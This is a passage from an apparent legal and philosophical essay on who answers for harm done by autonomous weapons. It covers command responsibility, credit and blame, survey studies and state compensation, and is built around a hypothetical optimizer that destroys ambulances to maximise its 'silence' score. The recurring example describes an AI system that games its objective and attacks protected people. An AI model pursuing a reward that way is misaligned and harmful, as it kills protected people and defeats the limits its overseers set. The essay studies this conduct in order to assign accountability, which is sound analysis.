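Later judges required more evidence of what the commander knew. In the 2004 appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber rejected a negligence standard and required information that had actually put the superior on notice, according to Malik, Nayak and colleagues in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026). Knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough. This standard would help a deployer who knew only that optimizers sometimes game their objectives. Article 28's "should have known"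 standard is broader, but Malik and colleagues warn that an autonomous system may give its commander no notice before the harm occurs.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) narrowed the duty in another way. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led an armed group, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they killed, raped and looted. Trial judges unanimously convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but appeals judges acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two (International Justice Monitor, 2018). According to the ICC's statement, the majority found that the trial judges had convicted him of some acts outside the charges and had misjudged what he could have done as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. An expert in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objected that the majority had set quite a low standard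 for commanders.

The ambulance weapon's commander could rely less on Bemba's defence. The headnotes to his appeal judgment, published by the ICC, make a commander's duty depend on their material ability to act. Investigating soldiers abroad means finding witnesses and getting them to talk, whereas a weapon may keep a log of what it attacked, and she can order its withdrawal without risking disobedience. While the weapon is out of radio contact, her situation is closer to Yamashita's, except that she could have foreseen the loss of contact and chosen a shorter mission.

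### Where the weapon differs from a soldier

| | A soldier | The ambulance weapon |
|---|---|---|
| An unlawful way to carry out the order | Can refuse it, or ask what the order means | Carries it out if it scores highest |
| Rules that the order does not repeat | Knows them from training | Has only the limits its makers built in |
| The threat of punishment | May deter | Has no effect |
| Blame for the attack | Takes the first share | Takes none |
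| After one violation | Other soldiers may behave differently | Every copy has learned the same plan |
| What the commander can do about it | Discipline the soldier or report the crime | Withdraw the weapon, have it corrected and report the strike |

An officer can leave "do not kill medics" out of an order because every soldier should already know it. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that military training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, which a machine lacks. A commander who deploys a machine therefore has to specify in advance the limits a soldier would already know, or make sure someone else has.

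Spadaro also considers punishment essential to the doctrine. Effective control over subordinates includes the ability to punish them or send them to court, and nobody can do either to a weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the ICC's trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining and holding back. On their reading, a commander represses a weapon's violations by having engineers fix the flaw, or by taking the weapon out of the field until they can. This may protect future victims better than punishment does, since one correction can change every copy, but it doesn't condemn anyone for the attack that has already happened.

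The phrase "went too far" fits soldiers better than it fits the weapon. Crootof explains in *War Torts* that the deployer of a weapon that resembles a rogue soldier is directly liable only if she ordered the unlawful act or otherwise contributed to it. Buchan and Tsagourias, however, call a system "rogue" only if it pursues a goal outside its commander's framework. In their view, a system that carries out an order in an unexpected way has not disobeyed and remains within her command. The ambulance weapon carried out its order in an unexpected way, so its deployer can't treat the attack as a departure from that order.

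### With nobody between the order and the attack

Most lawyers conclude from these differences that the doctrine does not cover the weapon itself. A superior answers for a subordinate's crime, and Spadaro argues that the crime must be complete, including a guilty mind. If the person who used the weapon had no guilty mind, that person committed no crime, so their own superior also escapes liability. Crootof calls it unjust to convict commanders for the unpredictable acts of a machine they cannot punish.

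Buchan and Tsagourias take the minority view that the relationship between a commander and an autonomous cyber weapon is much like that between an officer and a soldier, because both operate within an organised system of command. They think a wrongful act is enough to trigger the commander's responsibility, even if the one who committed it had no guilty mind. For example, if a soldier with a mental impairment kills civilians, his commander can still be responsible for not preventing it. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptions for people, who are normally capable of guilt, and that a machine is never capable of it.

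They also suggest that a machine might have the knowledge a crime requires if it recognises its target and its program makes the result certain. The ambulance weapon would meet this test because it correctly labelled the ambulance before destroying it. But a simple device that recognised a shape and fired would also meet it, so the test is a poor guide to guilt. Spadaro's reading is safer under the current text of Article 28.

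Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that command responsibility and other traditional forms of liability must evolve. Spadaro doubts that extending command responsibility is necessary or useful, because it would punish people for being in charge whether or not they were at fault. She would rather keep a human in enough control of the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does.

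Others conclude that the commander's share of responsibility grows. Spadaro quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who says that a chain of command has a responsible human at every level, from the commander-in-chief down to the private. An officer can pass authority to another person and supervise its use, but cannot pass it to something that bears no responsibility. On this view, the last human in the chain keeps whatever responsibility a soldier would have taken on. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) likewise proposes the doctrine as a model for defining how much control people should keep over autonomous weapons.

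This argument is convincing about what the commander must do beforehand. With no soldier to notice that a plan is unlawful, she needs to set tighter limits and ask more questions. But she is guilty only if she failed to perform one of her duties. Bo expects war-crimes law to move in this direction, from punishing people who attack to punishing people who fail to supervise.

The US Air Force gives a practical reason not to blame commanders for everything. Officers who must answer for things reasonably beyond their control will protect themselves by withholding authority from subordinates, which makes an army slower and reduces initiative. A deployer withholds authority from an optimizer by allowing it fewer targets or a shorter mission. That also has drawbacks, but it's often the precaution she should take under the law.

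### After the first strike

Even if no one is criminally responsible for the weapon's first attack on an ambulance, Spadaro argues that the attack puts both the user and her superior on notice. To avoid responsibility for later attacks, the superior may have to order the weapon out of service until engineers correct it.

A commander can learn a great deal from a single strike. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the weapon has learned to attack ambulances whenever they arrive. If it hasn't, it hits one only by mistake, in 1% of the missions where they appear. If it hits an ambulance on its first such mission, the two explanations become about equally likely, because 1% × 100% is nearly the same as 99% × 1%. If it hits another on the next such mission, the chance that it has learned to attack them rises to about 99%.

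She can find out before a second strike by checking the log, which records whether the weapon labelled the vehicle as an ambulance. If it did, and she sends the weapon unchanged against another battery where ambulances will arrive, she appears to accept the method, much like the Colombian officers who kept demanding body counts.

After one unexplained strike, the deployer knows there is roughly an even chance of another. That is reason enough to ground the weapon, but using it again may amount only to recklessness, which is normally not enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. If she leaves the log unread, she may escape conviction for a second attack, though her army can still discipline her. The general above her would then not be liable under Article 28, even if he should have ordered an inquiry, because no subordinate would have committed a crime.

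The general could not safely read the log and keep it from her. Under the Rome Statute, someone can commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one.

She may also send the weapon to engineers, who return it as corrected. In a passage reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), the majority in Bemba held that judges cannot fault a commander's measures merely because others carried them out badly. This protects her if she had good reason to rely on the engineers, but much less if they told her in a note that attacking ambulances now loses the weapon 3 points and she knows that the extra silence earns it 4, so that attacking them still raises its score. Buchan and Tsagourias read the judgment as still holding commanders to account for serious shortcomings they knew about and could have corrected.

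If the commander cannot recall a weapon that is still flying, she may have to warn the other side. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest this for a cyber weapon that is out of control in an enemy's network. The commander could similarly broadcast a warning to the battery's medics, but this would reveal what her weapon does.

A report about one copy of a weapon also matters to every unit that has the same version. Another copy may destroy a second ambulance hundreds of kilometres away, under an officer who has never heard of the first. She will have a good defence, but the headquarters that received the report and did not pass it on will not. International courts have refused to hold new commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a new commander who learns of a weapon's past violations should still have it corrected or withdrawn, and fails in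 her own duty if she uses it again unchanged.

### Writing the order for the ambulance case

The commander's original order was, in effect, "Keep the battery silent for 12 hours." She could instead have written to the operator who prepares the weapon:

"Keep the battery silent for up to 12 hours so that transport aircraft can land. Attack only launchers. Stop 20 minutes after the first shot. Do not activate the weapon until you have set these limits and checked that they work. If it hits anything else, withdraw it and report to me."

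The table compares her position under the two orders if somebody then attacks ambulances.

| What happened | Who departed from the order | The commander's position |
|---|---|---|
| She gave the short order to soldiers | The soldiers, because every order assumes the law | She answers for their crime if she knew or should have known of it and did too little |
| She gave the short order and the operator used the weapon | Nobody | She has no subordinate to blame, and must explain why she used the weapon without limits |
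| She gave the long order and the operator set the limits, but a hidden fault defeated them | Nobody | Strong, because she took the measures within her power |
| She gave the long order and the operator ignored the limits | The operator | Command responsibility can apply if the operator committed a crime that she should have known of |
| She gave the long order although she knew the weapon had no such settings | Nobody could have followed it | Weak, because her own words show that she saw the danger |

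Written limits don't affect the weapon unless somebody turns them into settings. In the last row, the long order leaves the deployer worse off than the short one would, because she can no longer claim she never considered that the weapon might attack something other than launchers.

The long order also gives the operator grounds to refuse. If the weapon can't be set to follow the limits, the operator can decline to activate it and tell the commander why, as a soldier could have done if ordered to attack the ambulances.

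## Dividing credit and blame for what the machine devised

The short order to keep the battery silent could also have led to a success that nobody planned. Suppose the weapon had learned in training to destroy the missile-loading crane first and the launchers second, which keeps the battery silent for 11 hours. The crane is military equipment, no medics die, and nobody on the staff had thought of the plan. The commander might well accept a medal for it. If she would, it seems unfair for her to say after the ambulance strike that the plan was the machine's idea.

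### One argument with two conclusions

The symmetry argument sets out this complaint in steps.

1. The commander deserves credit for the crane plan.
2. She stands in the same relation to the ambulance plan, because she gave the same order, used the same kind of weapon and foresaw neither plan.
3. Someone who stands in the same relation to a good result and a bad one deserves credit for the first if, and only if, she deserves blame for the second.
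4. Therefore she deserves blame for the ambulance plan.

Her lawyer can use the same argument in reverse. He keeps the second and third premises but replaces the first with the claim that the crane plan was too much the machine's own for her to deserve credit. It then follows that the ambulance plan was too much the machine's own for her to deserve blame.

Both arguments are logically valid, so the choice between them depends on whether she deserves credit for the crane plan. People have already had to divide the credit for several real discoveries made with machines.

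### Who got credit for a fleet, a Go move and a proof

In *EURISKO*, Lenat divided the credit for his program's win at the fleet-design tournament about 60/40 in his own favour. The program used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through its results, removed the design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. Yet he wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs, and that neither of them could have won alone.

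If both were necessary, we can't get a figure like 60% by asking who was necessary. Lenat seems to have based his share on the work of sorting good rules from bad ones. The commander did no such work on the ambulance weapon, but the makers did if they reviewed the training results and kept the versions that scored well. That work earns them some credit for a good plan, and it also gave them a chance to notice a bad one.

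A weapon's results depend on many more people than Lenat's fleet did. Bo calls it "a fraught exercise" to credit or blame autonomous weapons for their accuracy, because programmers, workers who label training data, and users all influence what the weapons do.

The Go program AlphaGo got the credit for a move it made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. On its 37th move, the second game saw AlphaGo play on the fifth line in a way that players learn to do only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who was in Seoul with the team from DeepMind, which built the program. He recalled that players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and Silver said that computers had discovered the idea.

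Observers suspected the human operator of misplacing the stone while the move looked bad, and credited the machine once it looked good. These judgments were consistent, because misplacing a stone and inventing a move are different acts. DeepMind's researchers could take credit for building a program that finds such moves without claiming to have devised this one.

People can later learn what a machine discovered and choose to use it. Silver says top players now study and use opening patterns that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, found by playing against itself. A player who understands such a pattern and chooses it at the right moment deserves some credit. Similarly, an officer who has read how the crane plan works and then orders it deserves some credit for that attack, and one who knowingly orders the ambulance plan deserves blame. The symmetry argument is strongest here because each officer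 knew the plan and chose it.

Mathematicians are still arguing about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge divided the credit by stages. He had set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and had guided the work to the right setting, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

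Some people gave him much less credit. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026), a Chinese profile of Alpöge, reports comments that Claude had proved the hypothesis and he had merely pulled the trigger. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided by early December who deserved the credit. Its president, Martin Bridson, said it would not award the prize until mathematicians had extracted enough knowledge that humans can understand, according to *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (IT之家, 2026). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that its rules, which also cover credit, date from a time when computers could do far less, but says their principles remain valid.

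If Alpöge's division is right, the people who set up the problem share the credit for the solution. For the ambulance weapon, those people are the makers, who wrote the objective and built the simulator. The commander only activated the finished weapon. People usually get blamed for pulling the trigger of a weapon, even though saying that someone merely pulled the trigger in mathematics belittles their part.

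A person who only started the machine gets little credit in any of these cases. This favours the lawyer's version of the argument, unless the third premise is false.

### Why blame can be easier to earn

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in a 2021 article that automation can create achievement gaps, the counterpart of responsibility gaps. When a machine does the difficult part of a job, the result may be excellent without being any person's achievement. In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, argued that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. A person who gets a language model to write a good essay with little effort can't take full credit for it. But she can be fully to blame if the essay contains falsehoods and she publishes it without checking.

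Credit for a result usually requires skill or effort, but carelessness can be enough for blame. Someone who bakes a cake from a friend's recipe gets no credit for inventing it, but she is at fault if she doesn't check the ingredients before serving it to a guest she knows is allergic to nuts.

An unplanned success may bring little credit. In August 2026, Claude was asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and failed to prove it, but found a different result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic calls this an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Whoever made the request can hardly claim the result as their own achievement. A commander who asked for silence didn't intend the burning of ambulances either, but the law required her to take precautions against harming protected people, while it did not require her to discover clever plans. This difference in her duties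 makes the second premise of the symmetry argument doubtful too.

Credit is sometimes easier to earn than blame. Clay's rules allow it to recommend that someone share a prize if the solution depended crucially on their earlier work. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this rule after OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved another of the prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The blogger imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme had led to the success. People can thus earn credit for a proof they did not help write. But a researcher who published an ordinary search algorithm would not normally be to blame just because a weapon maker later used it to train the ambulance weapon.

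People also dispute credit for earlier work. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning about a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied all the allegations. After an unlawful strike, by contrast, the makers and the commander would have an incentive to show that someone else's contribution mattered more.

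The asymmetry explains how the commander could be at fault for using the weapon carelessly, but it does not make her responsible for devising a plan to kill medics. If she deserves no credit for inventing the crane plan, she can't be blamed for inventing the ambulance plan either, because both judgments require that she came up with the plan herself.

The table separates how careful the commander was from how lucky she was. The careful commander has read the test reports and restricted the weapon's targets to launchers and their loading equipment, while the careless one has asked no questions and set no limits.

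| | The weapon finds the crane plan | The weapon attacks ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Careless commander | Little credit, because she was lucky | Blame for using the weapon without limits |
| Careful commander | Some credit for choosing and preparing the weapon well | Little or no blame, if a hidden fault defeated her limits |

Within each row, the commander made the same decision with the same knowledge. Yet the careless commander can deserve blame without having been eligible for credit, and the reverse is true of the careful one. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule.

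The careless commander deserves criticism even if the weapon finds the crane plan, because she took the same risk with the medics' lives either way. Her superiors are less likely to investigate her conduct when the battery has stopped firing and nobody has been wrongly killed.

### What survey experiments found

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, as the philosopher Joshua Knobe showed in 2003. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a programme to make money. The chairman has heard that it will also affect the environment and says he doesn't care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally.

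Knobe gave 42 other people a military version. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had intentionally done that. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people rated blame at 4.8 on average when the side effect was bad, but praise at only 1.4 when it was good.

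In 2018 a replication project repeated the chairman experiment with almost 8,000 people. Answers to the two versions differed by 1.75 standard deviations, a very large difference for a psychology experiment.

The chairman and the lieutenant both knew what the side effect would be. They resemble a commander who has read that her weapon burns ambulances and sends it out again. The experiments provide little evidence about a commander who never expected an attack on ambulances.

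In a 2024 study, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore assign credit and blame to AI users. Participants judged someone who had produced helpful or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model trained on that person's own earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave more credit for helpful text when the model had been trained on the user's own writing than when it was a standard one. For harmful text, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. This fits the view that credit depends more than blame does on what a person contributed, though judging an author is very different from judging a commander.

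Studies of weapons have concentrated on blame. In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when autonomous weapons were used, but also assigned responsibility to designers and programmers. In 2019 Bertram Malle and colleagues described a missile strike that would stop terrorists but might kill a child. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Among participants asked about the AI, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about it, compared with 51% of those asked about the drone. These participants mostly thought the strike should be launched, whichever of the three was deciding, but they distributed blame differently for humans and machines. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot, more than a machine, as part of a chain of command that can justify the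 decision. Neither study compared the credit people give when a weapon devises a lawful plan with the blame they assign when it devises an unlawful one in the same way.

In a 2020 study of AI-generated art, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that people assigned responsibility for the work differently depending on whether the AI was described as a tool or as an agent. An army could therefore influence whom the public holds responsible for a strike by how it describes the weapon.

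Surveys can help predict how the public, or the members of a military court, will react. One danger at a trial, Knobe's results suggest, is that people may infer that a commander intended the deaths partly because they were bad. A judge could warn the court to decide what the commander knew and wanted before considering how terrible the result was.

Surveys can't show what she deserves, because most people may be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether Knobe's effect is a bias or reflects what "intentionally" means. If it is a bias, it doesn't justify treating credit and blame differently. Treating them differently requires a separate reason, such as the difference between inventing a plan and neglecting a precaution.

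### Claiming successes and disowning failures

The symmetry argument still counts against a commander who accepts credit for what the weapon devises but denies blame. Suppose she wrote in her medal application that she chose the weapon because it finds methods no staff officer would think of. After the ambulance strike, she can't claim she never imagined it would use an unplanned method. The application is evidence of what she knew, and an investigator can ask why she set no limits on the weapon's methods when she expected them to surprise her.

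Her claim to credit might also be false. If she exaggerated her understanding of the weapon to get the medal, she should lose the medal. The exaggeration would show that she was dishonest about the crane attack, but investigators would still need other evidence of what she could have foreseen about the ambulances.

A manufacturer can face the same problem. If it advertises tactics that no enemy or ally has ever seen, it can't easily claim later that an unplanned tactic was unforeseeable. It could reply that it meant lawful tactics, and investigators would then ask what it did to prevent unlawful ones.

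A commander can avoid being accused of inconsistency if she says after the crane attack that the weapon found the plan and she only decided to use it. She can still be blamed for the ambulances if she ignored a warning about medics. But accepting the medal does not make her guilty if she had set sensible limits and a hidden fault made them fail.

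## Holding the state liable for what nobody could foresee

The medics' families may care more about compensation than about the commander's medal. Even if no officer was at fault, the state that deployed the weapon may owe something for the strike on the ambulance, because a state can be responsible under international law even when no one has committed a crime.

### The state answers for its forces

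Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) starts its legal analysis of AI targeting from the principle that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the details in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Conduct is wrongful if it counts as the state's own and breaches one of the state's international obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the army, counts as the state's. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in an official capacity.

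An international commission applied the same idea to Mexico after two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman called Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. It held Mexico responsible, even if the officers had exceeded their powers, because they had used their status as officers and the means it gave them.

In *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, Reisman quotes similar rules from the treaties on war. Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention IV makes a warring state that violates the convention's regulations liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats this and makes the state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

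A state can hardly avoid responsibility for a weapon's actions on the grounds that the weapon is not a member of its armed forces. Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon's actions are attributable to the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare it to a soldier or to an ordinary weapon. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) finds nothing unique about attributing the actions of existing military AI to a state. She would treat future weapons that can change their own rules of operation much like state organs.

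Malik and colleagues warn against relying on Article 8, which covers private groups and requires the state to have directed or controlled the particular operation. A state could then argue that it never controlled what its weapon did. That argument doesn't matter under Article 4, because the state's army ordered the mission and activated the weapon.

### Harm without a breach

Attribution makes the strike the state's act, but the state owes reparation only if the act broke a rule. The 2001 articles don't require intent or carelessness in general. They leave that to each rule, and many rules of humanitarian law require one or the other. The duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects, and perfidy requires an intent to betray the enemy's trust. If everyone took every feasible precaution and nobody could have expected the result,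 the state may have complied with all of these rules and still have killed people the law was supposed to protect.

Suppose the makers restricted the weapon to attacking launchers and tested it thoroughly in smoke, but an unusual heat pattern made it mistake an ambulance for a launcher. The law forbids making medical units the object of an attack, and the state can argue that the object of its attack was a launcher. Many lawyers would excuse a soldier who made the same mistake honestly and reasonably, so they may well excuse the state too.

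In the original ambulance case, the stronger reading is that the state attacked an ambulance, because the weapon's choice of target was how the state carried out its attack. A government lawyer could try a similar defence here, arguing that states act only through people and that the people involved aimed at the battery. But the ban on attacking medical units does not depend on anyone's purpose, and Mexico could not escape responsibility by showing that its government never wanted Caire dead. There was also no mistake to excuse, because the weapon identified the ambulances correctly.

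The gap is therefore limited to misidentifications made despite due care and rules that depend on purpose. If an unmanned convoy learned by itself to transmit humanitarian codes, the deception would be the state's act, but attributing it to the state would not establish the intent that perfidy requires.

### Getting a state to pay

A clear breach entitles the injured state to full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. The responsible state must also stop a continuing violation and, if circumstances require, guarantee that it won't happen again. For the ambulance weapon, that should mean correcting every copy.

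The families may still receive nothing. The ICRC notes that humanitarian law gives individual victims no right to compensation, so the claim belongs to their government. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for breaches during its military intervention there, though Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. Abraham points out in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the court called injured people the ultimate beneficiaries but gave them no claim of their own, so a government could spend all the money on infrastructure.

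Another part of the judgment could help a government that claims for the medics. A claimant normally has to prove the facts, but the court held that it could shift this burden to the side better placed to establish them. The attacker has the weapon's logs, objective and test results, while the claimant may have only the wreckage.

State immunity usually blocks families who sue a foreign state themselves, because it generally stops one country's courts from judging another's official acts. In 2012 the ICJ upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts over crimes by German forces in the Second World War, although Germany accepted that the acts had been unlawful. The attacking state's own courts may not help either. American law excludes claims arising from US forces' combat activities in time of war. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some victims sued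 the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected all these claims in 1992.

The US Supreme Court gave contractors a further defence in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. A court might not find an optimizer's specifications precise enough, because the government may have approved a reward of one point per silent hour, but nobody specified an attack on ambulances. The duty to warn covers only known dangers, which gives a manufacturer a reason not to check whether the optimizer would produce unlawful plans.

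The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro as saying that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse".

Governments often pay voluntarily instead, without accepting a legal duty to do so. The sums vary widely, as do payments under settlements and treaties.

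| Incident | Payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 (290 dead) | $61.8 million for the families of Iranian victims | Settlement in 1996, with no admission of fault |
| Italian cable car cut by a US military jet, 1998 (20 dead) | About $1.9 million per victim | Italian law, with the United States covering 75% under a NATO agreement |
| Drone strike that killed the hostage Giovanni Lo Porto, 2015 | About €1.2 million | Voluntary US payment |
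| US air attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 (42 dead) | $6,000 per death | Voluntary US payment |

Lo Porto's family received roughly 200 times as much as the family of each person killed at the hospital. According to *War Torts*, the US paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007.

### War torts

Under strict liability, whoever causes a certain kind of harm has to pay for it, however careful they were. Domestic law often applies this rule to dangerous but lawful activities, such as keeping a tiger or blasting rock. In *War Torts*, Crootof proposes applying strict liability to autonomous weapons. She defines a war tort as a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone has committed a war crime.

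The state that fielded the weapon would pay, since it has the money and the most control over the weapon's design and use. Claimants would not have to show that anyone had been careless, which Crootof thinks would be nearly impossible to prove with such a complex system. The state could defend itself by proving that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. The risk medics take in driving to a burning battery is hardly unreasonable, because rescuing the wounded is their job and the law protects them while they do it.

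Crootof considers the ICJ a poor place for such claims because it can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. When she wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted that jurisdiction as generally compulsory. She suggests a special tribunal with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims. This would help victims who can't afford a case or whose governments have political reasons not to bring one.

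This version of the proposal removes the need to prove carelessness, but it covers only violations, so the state can still dispute whether the careful mistake in smoke was a violation. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. That would cover a strike on a civilian ambulance that the weapon misidentified as a launcher. But if the ambulance crews belong to the enemy's army, they are not civilians, and a scheme limited to civilian harm would not compensate their families.

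### What happened when a satellite fell on Canada

States have already accepted strict liability for one dangerous technology. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. For collisions in space, the claimant also has to prove fault. The difference makes sense because satellite operators, unlike people on the ground, chose to take part in a risky activity.

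In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

The medics resemble people on the ground under a falling satellite, since they did not choose the weapon and had no control over its objective. However, satellites rarely hurt anyone, and in 1972 each superpower could expect to be a victim as well as a launcher. A state with many autonomous weapons would expect to pay compensation far more often than it received it. It is also easier to identify the owner of a fallen satellite than to work out whose missile hit an ambulance when several armies are firing.

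### Whether the state should pay for surprises

The case for strict liability is partly about fairness. The state chose an optimizer because such a system might find methods that nobody had planned, and the state benefits when those methods are lawful. The medics get none of the benefit, so it is hard to justify leaving them uncompensated when an unlawful method harms them.

Strict liability also gives the state a reason to use a dangerous weapon less often. Suppose the weapon attacks an ambulance in 1% of missions, two medics die each time, and the state owes $1 million per death. Over 500 missions, the state can expect five attacks and owe $10 million, or $20,000 per mission. If it had to pay only for carelessness and had taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing, so flying fewer missions would save it nothing. Under strict liability, if a search for unlawful plans reduced the rate to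 0.1%, the state would save $9 million.

The same figures support the objection that states will treat compensation as the price of killing people. A state that spends far more than $20,000 on the missiles for each mission may just add compensation for the medics to its costs. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, the expected bill would be only $120 per mission. Abraham reports that Crootof herself later doubted that liability would directly make states more careful. Payment therefore has to come on top of the ban on attacking ambulances, since by itself it would work like a penalty in a weapon's score, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

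Abraham also rejects the comparison with hazardous peacetime activities such as blasting rock, where injuries are normally an unwanted side effect, because injuring people is partly the aim in war. He would limit compensation to breaches of the law of war, and uses a lavender plant outside his window to distinguish wronging someone from only harming her. He wrongs a passer-by if he fails to secure the pot and it falls on her, but if she turns out to have a severe allergy to lavender, he may have harmed her without wronging her. He accepts that there can be good reasons to pay for harm that isn't a wrong, as workers' compensation does, but thinks such payments need a separate justification.

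The example fits ordinary collateral damage better than it fits an optimizer. Armies buy optimizers partly for their unexpected methods, but nobody keeps lavender because it might affect passers-by in unexpected ways. This is a reason to make the state pay for harm from a method it could not have foreseen. It doesn't settle whether the state should also pay for every lawful strike.

Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that a rule close to strict liability would probably disturb the balance of interests in the law of war. For example, a defender might put more civilians near its launchers if every injured civilian cost the attacker money.

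States may refuse to consent to such liability, and the UN talks ended in November 2026 without even a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Crootof replies that governments often mind moral blame more than paying. Soon after the United States shot down the Iranian airliner, it offered money to the victims' families, even as Iran was calling the shootdown a massacre, but the United States never admitted fault. She thinks states would accept responsibility more easily if there were a separate word for wrongs that are not crimes.

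That separation could also let everyone escape blame. The US Navy publicly punished nobody for shooting down the airliner, and a government that can settle a claim without explaining the strike has less reason to find out what went wrong. In the ambulance case, it might pay the families and leave the weapon's objective unchanged. War torts would not prevent a criminal trial, but they would produce evidence for one only if the tribunal could demand the weapon's logs.

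### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 more than 30 countries signed a convention to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine, which would assess claims for damage from Russia's invasion. Such a body can decide what Russia owes without Russia's agreement, but that doesn't secure the money to pay victims. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) had already criticised such one-off institutions for helping only particular, politically popular groups of victims.

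Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, propose that states compensate any civilian whom their military operations harm. They base this on an American scheme from the Second World War that compensates civilian contractors for war injuries. Like the workers' compensation that Abraham mentions, that scheme does not require anyone to show that the injury was wrongful.

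An article in Responsible Statecraft calls for a treaty that imposes liability for civilian harm from AI. The treaty would also require disclosure of algorithms after a strike and give independent investigators a legal right of access, as in aviation accident investigations. These requirements would make it harder for a state to pay compensation without explaining the strike.

*Law at the Speed of AI* defines AI agents broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. It warns that strict liability could discourage the use of such agents if deployers cannot manage or insure the risk. This concern is more serious for a private company than for a state that can pay from taxes.

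In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed a form of accountability that involves no payment. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm who was responsible for the deployment and that someone had assessed proportionality, and identify the targets and foreseeable side effects. Legislators could then question the technical reviewers in closed session. The proposal requires no treaty, but they found that at most one of the six national oversight bodies they examined could lawfully receive such a notice today.

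If a country extended this rule to the ambulance weapon, a 12-hour mission could end before the notice arrived. The notice would also omit an attack on ambulances if nobody had foreseen it. But legislators could ask whether the tests had included medics, and the answer would be on record before the next mission.

### The ambulance strike under each regime

The table assumes that the ambulance crews belong to the enemy's army.

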